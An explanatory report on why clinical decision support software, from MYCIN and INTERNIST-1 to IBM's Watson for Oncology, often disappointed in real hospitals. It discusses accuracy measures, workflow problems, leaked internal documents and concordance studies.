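# Why clinical decision support systems repeatedly failed in real hospitals

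## What clinical decision support is and what counts as failure

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians advice, warnings or risk estimates about a particular patient. Examples include a warning that a newly ordered drug will react badly with one the patient already takes, a score for the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a ranked list of diseases that might explain a fever. These systems date from the 1970s, and nearly every American hospital now uses some. PUFF, which interprets lung-function tests, went into service in San Francisco in 1977 and later sold to hundreds of sites (Coiera, 2003, *Clinical Decision Support Systems*). But many other systems did well in their developers' tests and then disappointed in hospitals.

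Definitions of clinical decision support vary in breadth. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies the term to any system meant to improve decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The January 2026 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists documentation templates and reference information among such tools. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* repeats a stricter test proposed by Jeremy Wyatt and David Spiegelhalter, under which the software must use at least two items of data about a patient and produce advice specific to the case. The choice of definition affects any claim about failure, because a blank form for discharge notes can hardly fail in the way a diagnostic program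 can. This report uses the term in close to the strict sense, for software that gives advice about a particular patient.

### Rules, risk models and language models

The oldest systems are called expert systems because they run on knowledge that human specialists wrote down. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides such a program into a base of IF-THEN rules, an "inference engine" that applies the rules to the patient's data, and a display that shows the clinician the result. For example, a rule might show a warning if a clinician orders a penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics, used rules. Other expert systems store disease profiles instead. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, holds rough probabilities that link more than 4,500 signs, symptoms and test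 results to more than 2,000 diseases. The user enters the findings, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses with a justification for each. Anyone can read a rule and dispute it, but somebody has to write every rule and revise it when medical practice changes.

Analysts build statistical risk models from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, rather than having someone write the rules. They fit a formula that weighs age, blood pressure, laboratory results and other factors to separate the patients who fell ill from those who did not. The formula gives each new patient a score, and an alert appears if the score is above a threshold the hospital has chosen. The Epic sepsis model, which comes with a widely used American health record system, is one example. The weights depend on which hospitals supplied the data and how their staff recorded it, and clinicians often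 cannot tell what produced a high score.

Language models, such as GPT-4o, are AI models trained on text. They can read a doctor's notes and answer in free prose, with no fixed list of inputs or outputs. This removes much of the form-filling that older diagnostic programs required. It also makes testing harder, because rewording a question may change the answer, and nobody can list in advance everything a clinician might ask.

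### How widespread these systems are

Decision support spread as part of the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps its patients' notes, orders and results. The HITECH Act of 2009, a US law that rewarded health care organisations for adopting such technology, made decision support one of the criteria for certifying a record system. By 2017, according to AHRQ, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had a record system with some form of decision support. Sutton and colleagues report that 40.2% of US hospitals had *advanced* decision support that year. The two figures are compatible because even a simple allergy check counts as some form of decision support.

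Language models reached clinicians much faster. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a *JAMA* study that tracked the use of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, among 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and another 14% concerned diagnosis. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that electronic records, by contrast, spread slowly and only after the government stepped in. He also said that there is little information on how the use of AI affects patients, which his study did not examine.

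Headline figures on "AI use" overstate how much AI advises physicians. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, more than 80% of 1,692 physicians reported using AI at work, up from the AMA's figure of 38% in 2023. But *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of the physicians in a survey by the vendor Doximity said they used AI daily. All of these figures are self-reported.

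Hospitals have also been building generative AI, which produces text, into the record. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a study of 2,174 US hospitals that classed 31.5% as early adopters in 2024. Much of this software writes notes rather than giving advice. By 2025, 62% of hospitals using the Epic record had a tool that drafts notes from the conversation between clinician and patient, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted*. Drafting notes is not decision support as defined here, but a mistake in a draft can become an input to a system that does give advice.

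### From data entry to the patient

Sutton and colleagues describe a reminder system meant to ensure that patients whose spleen had been removed got their vaccines, since these patients have a higher risk of infections such as pneumococcal and meningococcal disease. The system looked for the operation on the problem list, the part of the record where staff enter a patient's main conditions. Of the patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy somewhere, 71% had no such entry on the problem list, so the reminder could not appear for them. The medical advice was right, but the data the system needed was in another part of the record, and the developers had to build a second system to get the problem lists filled in.

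Even when the entry is in place, the computation can go wrong, for example if the vaccine schedule has changed and nobody has updated the rule. The display can also go wrong if the reminder interrupts a different task or reaches a surgeon who leaves vaccination to the family doctor. Sutton and colleagues note that systems disrupt work when they are separate from the health record or do not match the order in which clinicians take in information. Informaticians call this workflow mismatch.

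The clinician's decision can then fail in two opposite ways. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings, including important ones, after seeing many that did not matter. Dismissing a warning is called an alert override. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. At an FDA town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials distinguished errors of commission, in which the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. They added that the bias grows in urgent situations, when there is no time to consider other information.

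A good decision helps a patient only if it leads to care that changes the outcome. After a clinician decides to vaccinate, for example, a nurse must give the vaccine, and the patient must be one who would otherwise have gone without it and caught the infection. Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, call this sequence an information value chain: a clinician uses the system, learns something from it, changes a decision, changes the care given, and the patient does better. No step guarantees the next, so if each of the five succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the patient would benefit in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

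Bowden and Coiera reviewed shared patient records in emergency and out-of-hours care. These records supply information without giving advice, but the early steps in using them are the same as for decision support. In one English evaluation, staff at out-of-hours and walk-in centres opened the shared record in 4% of all encounters, and in 21% of encounters where the patient had one. Bowden and Coiera found that none of 22 studies had measured the effect on the quality or safety of care.

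Decision theory gives the idea a compact form. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, defines the value of information as a difference between two expected utilities, where an expected utility is the probability of a good result weighted by what that result is worth after its costs:

value of information = EU(acting on the new information) − EU(carrying on as before)

Even accurate advice has zero value if the clinician carries on as before, because the two terms are then equal. The value can be negative if the clinician acts on wrong advice.

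### Five meanings of failure

"The system failed" can therefore describe quite different events, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Clinicians may not use the system at all. Coiera writes that most of the early diagnostic programs never got beyond the research laboratory, partly because they lacked clinicians' support. Many did not fit into the process of care and required extra effort from busy people. He thinks it is "perhaps dangerous" to blame technophobia, because staff use a system if they believe it helps them and will probably reject it if they don't, whatever its true value.

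The advice may be wrong. A risk model may flag patients at low risk and miss those at high risk, or a program may recommend an unsafe treatment.

Clinicians may ignore correct advice, but this is hard to establish because dismissing a pointless warning is good judgement. Before a 90% override rate can be treated as evidence of carelessness, someone has to check how many of the overridden warnings deserved a response.

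The software may malfunction, meaning that it does something its designers did not intend. A rule that stops firing after an upgrade is a malfunction even if the rule is medically correct. The vaccination reminder is a borderline case because the program ran as written but had no effect for seven in ten patients.

Clinicians may also follow sound advice without patients being any better off. AHRQ reports that computerised ordering with decision support reliably prevents prescribing errors but may not reduce the overall rate of harm from drugs, because it does not catch errors at other stages, such as giving the drug to the patient.

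These distinctions matter because fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. If clinicians are ignoring good advice, a hospital might make the alerts harder to dismiss, but doing that when the advice is often wrong leads to more bad treatment. Leaving a system unused wastes money but protects patients from its mistakes.

### Measuring accuracy

Studies of whether the advice is right often use four measures. In an invented example, a system screens 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have a disease. Its sensitivity is 60%, meaning it flags 60% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it doesn't flag 90% of the patients without the disease.

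| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. Here it is 18 out of 115, or about 16%. Roughly five alarms in six are false, even though the system classifies 90% of healthy patients correctly. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by more than thirty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones.

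The same system's positive predictive value changes with how common the disease is. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, there would be 180 true alarms and 70 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 72%. If the 30 cases were scattered among 10,000 patients, there would be 18 true alarms and 997 false ones, and the value would drop below 2%. To raise it to 50% in the original example without losing any true alarms, the developers would have to increase specificity from 90% to about 98%. Even a fairly good system should therefore be expected to produce mostly false alarms for rare conditions, so alert fatigue is partly a result of how rare those conditions are.

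Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is a poor measure here. The system gets 891 of the 1,000 right, but a program that never flagged anybody would get 970 right while missing all 30 patients who should have been flagged.

A positive predictive value of 16% can be acceptable, depending on how staff respond to an alarm. A flagged patient is about five times as likely to have the disease as an average one (16% against 3%). Taking a second look at 115 patients at the bedside to find the 18 who have the disease may be worthwhile, but giving all 115 a powerful drug would expose 97 people to it unnecessarily. The value of the alarms also depends on whether staff had already spotted the 18.

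The fourth measure, AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), applies to systems that give a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing models. But it does not depend on how common the disease is, so it does not show what share of alarms will be false. If the invented system reported only its flag, with no finer score and with ties counting as half, its AUROC would be 0.75, which looks respectable even though most of the system's alarms are false.

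A high AUROC can also come from label leakage, in which the model uses data that already reflect clinicians' suspicion, such as an order for a blood culture. The model then "predicts" a condition that staff have already begun to treat.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single study covers the whole chain. Developers' own studies can show that a program is able to give good advice, but usually on cases the developers selected and with carefully entered data. External validation tests a program on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. It shows whether the program is still accurate there, but not whether anyone acted on its output. Leaked documents and court records can reveal problems that a company never published, but they cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur, because they come to light when something has gone wrong.

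Alert logs record every warning and dismissal, which gives researchers a large amount of data, but they do not record why clinicians dismissed the warnings. Researchers can learn the reasons by watching and interviewing clinicians, though these studies cover only a few sites. Measuring the effect on patients requires outcome studies. A comparison of a hospital before and after installation can mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of the software. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem, but if it finds no benefit, it may not show where the process failed.

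Researchers can give the same simulated case to doctors with and without a language model and compare their answers. But the case writer has already chosen which facts to include, and the doctors have no other patients waiting. Doctors in trials at working clinics have to find the relevant facts themselves while other patients wait. These trials take longer, and the clinic may have moved on to a newer model by the time the results appear.

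## Developers' studies of the early expert systems

MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were the best-known medical expert systems of the 1970s, and neither entered routine care. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Both performed respectably against doctors in tests that their developers ran. The developers also wrote frankly about why the programs were not adopted, and in MYCIN's case the reasons were mostly unrelated to the quality of its advice.

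### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN began as a plan for something closer to a modern drug alert. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history by MYCIN's developers, the Stanford group wanted a program that would check prescriptions and warn about inappropriate antibiotics. It would have needed data from three separate computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology service. The group realised that such a program would need expert knowledge of antibiotics anyway, and that a program with that knowledge could advise doctors directly if they typed in the facts themselves. The developers no longer had to link the three computers, but doctors had to retype data those computers already held.

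The program's knowledge consisted of IF-THEN rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates several into English. Under RULE037, if an organism's identity is not known for certain, and it stains gram-negative in a standard laboratory test, is rod-shaped, and grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

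MYCIN ran its rules backwards, from conclusions to conditions. To determine an organism's class, it searched for rules with conclusions about class, such as RULE037, and then tried to establish each rule's conditions. It used other rules to do this where it could, and otherwise prompted the doctor to enter the information.

Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain, 0.9 sure of the rod shape and 0.7 sure that the organism grows in air. MYCIN takes the lowest of these values as its confidence in the conditions as a whole and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

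0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.4, the program uses it to remove 40% of the remaining doubt:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74

Supporting evidence therefore raises the combined value, which never exceeds 1. Specialists chose these numbers by judgement, although they look like probabilities. Nobody had counted how often rod-shaped, gram-negative organisms turned out to be Enterobacteriaceae. Other rules used the organism to select a drug. For *Bacteroides*, for example, MYCIN gave clindamycin 0.99 and tetracycline 0.28.

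### MYCIN against the specialists

An early test on bloodstream infections was hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) fixed the first problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had received and sent all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, to eight specialists elsewhere. They did not tell these specialists that one of the prescribers was a program.

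| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
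| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of 80. The significance test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it does not show that MYCIN was the best. It is fair to conclude that the program prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these ten cases. It also prescribed drugs sparingly, whereas the treating doctors gave two or three antimicrobials in eight cases, and in six of those one or none would have been enough.

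MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, partly because experts disagree. In one case, MYCIN and four evaluators chose penicillin alone, while the other four evaluators added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. The cases were also deliberately difficult. But all ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study did not test what MYCIN would recommend for a feverish, confused patient who turned out to have something else.

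### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

INTERNIST-1 used disease profiles instead of rules. An earlier version had included far more anatomical detail and, as *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* recounts, was slow and often got stuck in loops. The simpler program had over 500 profiles, each listing the findings that can occur in a disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain the three numbers behind each score. Evoking strength says how strongly a finding suggests the disease. Frequency says how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import says how much a finding demands an explanation, whatever the disease. The program converted these into points:

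| Value on the scale | Finding present and on the profile (evoking strength) | Finding on the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In an example with an invented patient and the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, the disease gets 10 points for a history of chronic alcoholism, 10 for spider-like blood vessels on the skin, and 4 for jaundice. It loses 15 because most people with the disease have a fever and this patient does not, and another 10 for a symptom of medium importance that the disease cannot explain, which brings the total to −1.

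INTERNIST-1 judged a disease mainly by how far its total exceeded those of its competitors. It treated diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Once the leading disease was 90 points ahead, slightly more than a single decisive finding was worth, the program diagnosed it. If the gap was smaller, the program requested more information. After each diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so that it could diagnose several diseases in one patient. It could not retract a diagnosis if later evidence contradicted it.

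### INTERNIST-1 on published hard cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They had never drawn practice cases from that year, and they left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the test. Of 42 cases, they kept the 19 in which the program had a profile for every major diagnosis.

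Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, counting those it ranked first only tentatively. The hospital's own clinicians got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The program named 11 diseases that the patients didn't have, while the clinicians and the experts named 13 each.

This puts the program close to the clinicians, but the selection of cases helped it. INTERNIST-1 was bound to miss at least one major diagnosis in the other 23 cases. The developers defended excluding them, arguing that a program cannot reach a diagnosis that is not in its knowledge base. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the method of reasoning, but a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the knowledge base contains the answer.

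The program's most common error in the study, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it treated low blood potassium as a result of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. It should have treated the low potassium as a possible trigger of the disorder and looked for what else had lowered it. The program also could not reason about time or anatomy. It mistook pancreatitis for a liver tumour because it could not determine which organ was pressing on the stomach. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

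### Why neither program entered routine care

MYCIN's developers thought their program gave good advice, but they did not try it on a ward. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter by the MYCIN team, gives the reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. On a busy day, the consultation might have taken half an hour or an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

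The developers expected doctors to reject MYCIN and never offered it to them, although this account is often cited as evidence that doctors did reject it. They also admit to other motives. Two of their infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and they had become more interested in the program's computer science problems than in installing it.

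The forecast is still plausible, because INTERNIST-1 was even slower to use. Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a typical analysis took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time. Clinicians spent much of that time translating the case into the program's vocabulary, which had about 3,550 terms in 1982 and eventually 5,000. MYCIN's questions needed only short answers, but doctors had to wait for the program to ask about facts they already knew were crucial. Its developers designed it that way to avoid the problem of understanding ordinary English, which language models largely remove.

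Building the knowledge base and keeping it current was another burden. For each new disease in INTERNIST-1, a contributor read 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks of full-time work, and Miller estimates that the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010. He explains that this was feasible because the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1–3% a year, whereas the best treatments change within a few years. MYCIN recommended treatments, and its developers stopped work on it in late 1978. Within five years, a new generation of cephalosporin antibiotics had made much of its advice obsolete.

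MYCIN's scope was also a problem. Its knowledge was strongest on bloodstream infections and meningitis, so a doctor needed a fair idea of the diagnosis before consulting it. Liability was less clearly an obstacle. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions their study left open, but the MYCIN team did not cite fear of lawsuits as a reason for shelving the program.

Their next system, ONCOCIN, somewhat supports the workflow explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and a Stanford clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. Doctors entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they already had to fill in, so the program replaced a task instead of adding one. The MYCIN team report that this took five to seven minutes per patient, after half an hour of training. ONCOCIN also had an easier subject, since the trial protocols already set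 out most of the rules.

### The "Greek oracle"

INTERNIST-1's developers came to think they had misunderstood what doctors wanted. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that so few doctors had adopted the early programs partly because designers had given them such an ambitious role. The doctor brought a case to the program, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. This wasted the doctor's skill at observing patients and left the doctor unable to choose which part of the program's knowledge to use. Miller later wrote that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN on much the same model, summarised the criticism and agreed with it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991).

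Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, kept its disease profiles but ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions within seconds or minutes. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter a few puzzling findings. QMR listed 135 possibilities for the combination of fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, with subacute bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining) at the top.

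The oracle model was probably only part of the problem with QMR, which went on sale in the early 1990s. Sales eventually faltered, and the program was off the market by 2010. Miller suspects that buyers got too little training, because even capable doctors at his demonstrations could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture.

Berner and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The correct diagnosis appeared in the programs' lists in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that experts had thought reasonable, but each program also added about two relevant possibilities per case that the experts had not considered. Such a list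 may well help a doctor who can recognise the two good suggestions and ignore the rest, but it is of little use to someone who will defer to it.

If so, scoring the program alone measures the wrong thing. In a lecture, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (2002), Miller argued that evaluators should study whether the doctor and the program together do better than either alone.

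### The Leeds abdominal pain program

In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal had been testing a program on live patients since the early 1970s. It was not an expert system in the strict sense, since it relied on counts from past patients instead of specialists' rules. For someone with sudden abdominal pain, it applied Bayes' rule to a short list of diseases such as appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and bowel obstruction:

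probability of disease ∝ how common it is × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

Here P(finding | disease) is the share of past patients with the disease who had the finding. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the findings are independent within each disease. They often aren't, and the program then counts the same evidence twice. INTERNIST-1 had a similar fault. It gave separate points for bilirubin in the blood and in the urine, although one usually accompanies the other.

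De Dombal and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared a diagnostic program with the hospital's doctors on 304 patients. The program diagnosed 91.8% of cases correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Adams and colleagues (1986) then studied the program in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. After the centres introduced it, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share with a burst appendix fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

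These results are impressive, but it is disputed how much of the gain came from the computer. To use the program, doctors had to record the same items for every patient on a structured form, and they later learned how accurate their diagnoses had been. Either could improve diagnosis without the computer. Charles Friedman and Jeremy Wyatt, in their textbook *Evaluation Methods in Medical Informatics* (1997), call the benefit of the form a checklist effect. The Leeds group had already reported in a 1974 follow-up that doctors' own performance improved during the trial and slipped back after it ended, and they suggested that the discipline and regular feedback had helped.

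Comparing the periods before and after installation cannot show whether the benefit came from the computer's advice or from the form and feedback. Separating them requires a group of doctors who get the form and feedback without the advice. Patients gain either way, but a hospital that could get most of the benefit from a paper form would have little reason to buy the program.

### HELP and data already in the computer

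The HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City avoided the data-entry problem almost entirely, because it was the hospital's information system. Coiera describes how, from 1980, it handled admissions, discharges and orders, and ran its medical logic automatically as staff entered data for those purposes, so nobody had to decide to consult it.

One of its uses was infection control. In his 2002 lecture, Miller summarises a 1986 study by Evans and colleagues of a program that searched patients' data for hospital-acquired infections and questionable antibiotic use. Over two months, staff using the program found more infections than before and spent 35% as much time looking. The program also identified 37 patients whose antibiotics were inappropriate for their infections. It was similar to the prescription monitor that the Stanford group had set aside to build MYCIN.

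The evidence that such prompts change what doctors do is firmer. In a 1976 crossover study by Clement McDonald, which Miller also cites, nine physicians responded to 51% of 327 events when a computer prompted them and to 22% of 385 events when it did not. The prompts came from simple protocols on subjects such as high blood pressure and drug side effects. McDonald attributed many of the lapses to the limits of human attention, which a reminder can compensate for even if it contains nothing the doctor doesn't already know.

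Laboratories offered a similar advantage. PEIRS, an expert system that wrote comments on blood and urine tests, interpreted 80 to 100 reports a day with about 95% accuracy, according to Coiera, and a pathologist could correct its drafts. Such systems avoid long consultations by addressing only questions they can answer from stored data. Hospital computers in the 1980s stored potassium levels and drug orders but seldom a usable account of how a patient's pain had begun, so HELP's approach did not solve the problem that INTERNIST-1 had taken on.

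### What builders can learn from their own tests

The MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 studies were careful. The Stanford team concealed which answers were the computer's and made no changes to MYCIN for the test, and the Pittsburgh team tested INTERNIST-1 on cases it had not been run on before. Their results are good evidence that the programs' medical knowledge was sound. A program's builders can also trace its errors to their source, as Miller and colleagues did, which outsiders cannot do without access to the program's workings.

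But in both studies someone had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings. Miller calls such evaluations "in vitro" and considers them the right way to begin, since they put no patient at risk. But he thinks only use in real care can show whether a program is too clumsy for busy clinicians or its advice too poor to be worth their time.

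## Leaked documents, audits and court records on commercial products

The developers of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 published their programs' faults. A company with a product on sale has good reasons not to, so some of the most revealing evidence about commercial decision support comes from documents the sellers never meant to publish. This evidence includes leaked slides about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a University of Texas audit of a related project, and a US criminal case against Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company.

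### How IBM sold and trained Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year, IBM arranged for Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a version to recommend cancer treatments. Within a few years IBM was selling Watson for Oncology, which did more business in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT. An IBM sales representative said the system could identify "even new approaches" to cancer.

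Watson marked each patient's possible treatments green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had decided what it should recommend, and the program searched separately for journal articles to display in support. Some users thought the advice came from the articles. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that the articles did not always match the advice. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes.

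STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The oncologists had to assign colours to the treatments for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision. They still assigned a colour to each treatment because the program required one. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to a trial.

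That is a reasonable defence of an expert system such as MYCIN, whose specialists also chose their certainty factors by judgement. But IBM did not sell Watson as the opinions of a couple of dozen New York doctors. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she meant Watson in general. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

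Like the earlier expert systems, Watson was hard to keep up to date. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, while updating Watson meant adding new literature and new cases. Staff also still had to enter data by hand, and at Jupiter a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details.

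### The 2017 slides

In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, presented two sets of slides that circulated widely among the division's managers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes the portions its reporters saw. Norden wrote that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". He mainly blamed the system's training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained it on "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed.

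Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' records in 2014, but that IBM had found synthetic cases more suitable. Old records reflect old treatments, and doctors can write new cases as soon as the standard of care changes. This is a fair point, and well-chosen synthetic cases might train such a system adequately. But IBM had told customers something different. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

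Norden's best-known example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label prominently warns that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received the advice.

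If that is right, the test worked in this case. But hospitals were already using the product, and STAT quotes no reply on whether the version on sale would have given the same answer. The cancer centre also explained only this case, while Norden had referred to several.

Later reports were more reassuring than the evidence allowed. STAT wrote that the documents did not mention any harm to patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) stated that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive attributed to STAT the claim that none had died. Establishing either claim would require checking what happened to the patients, and nothing in STAT's account suggests that Norden had done so.

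IBM called the account "not an accurate or timely representation", Morris reports. It said it had released 11 updates in the previous year and added national guidelines for several cancers. The slides were a year old when STAT published them, so they describe Watson in mid-2017, not later versions. Norden had suggested that working with Cota, a data company, could improve Watson, and he took a job at Cota that August. This is some reason to be cautious about his proposed remedies, but many of the complaints came from customers. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

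### Why agreement with doctors proved little

IBM's main public evidence for Watson was a series of concordance studies, in which researchers counted how often its advice matched the treatment local oncologists chose. Norden wrote that the studies' design made negative findings unlikely.

Watson for Oncology's measured agreement with doctors depended heavily on what counted as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea, seven of which, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown. The doctors' choice was among Watson's green options in 55% of cases and among its orange ("worth considering") options in 29%. Concordance was therefore 55% if only green options counted as agreement, and 84% if orange ones did too. In another 10% of cases, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson had marked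 red, and in 6% Watson did not list their treatment.

Whatever the counting rule, comparing Watson's recommendations with the doctors' does not show which were right, and both may be wrong even when they match. A hospital would most want the system to disagree when its doctors are making a mistake. If Watson always agreed with them, it could save time or offer reassurance, but it would never improve a treatment decision. Vincent The, of a Dutch company working with IBM, told STAT that his firm was not interested in concordance and wanted to know whether the system "will challenge us in our thinking".

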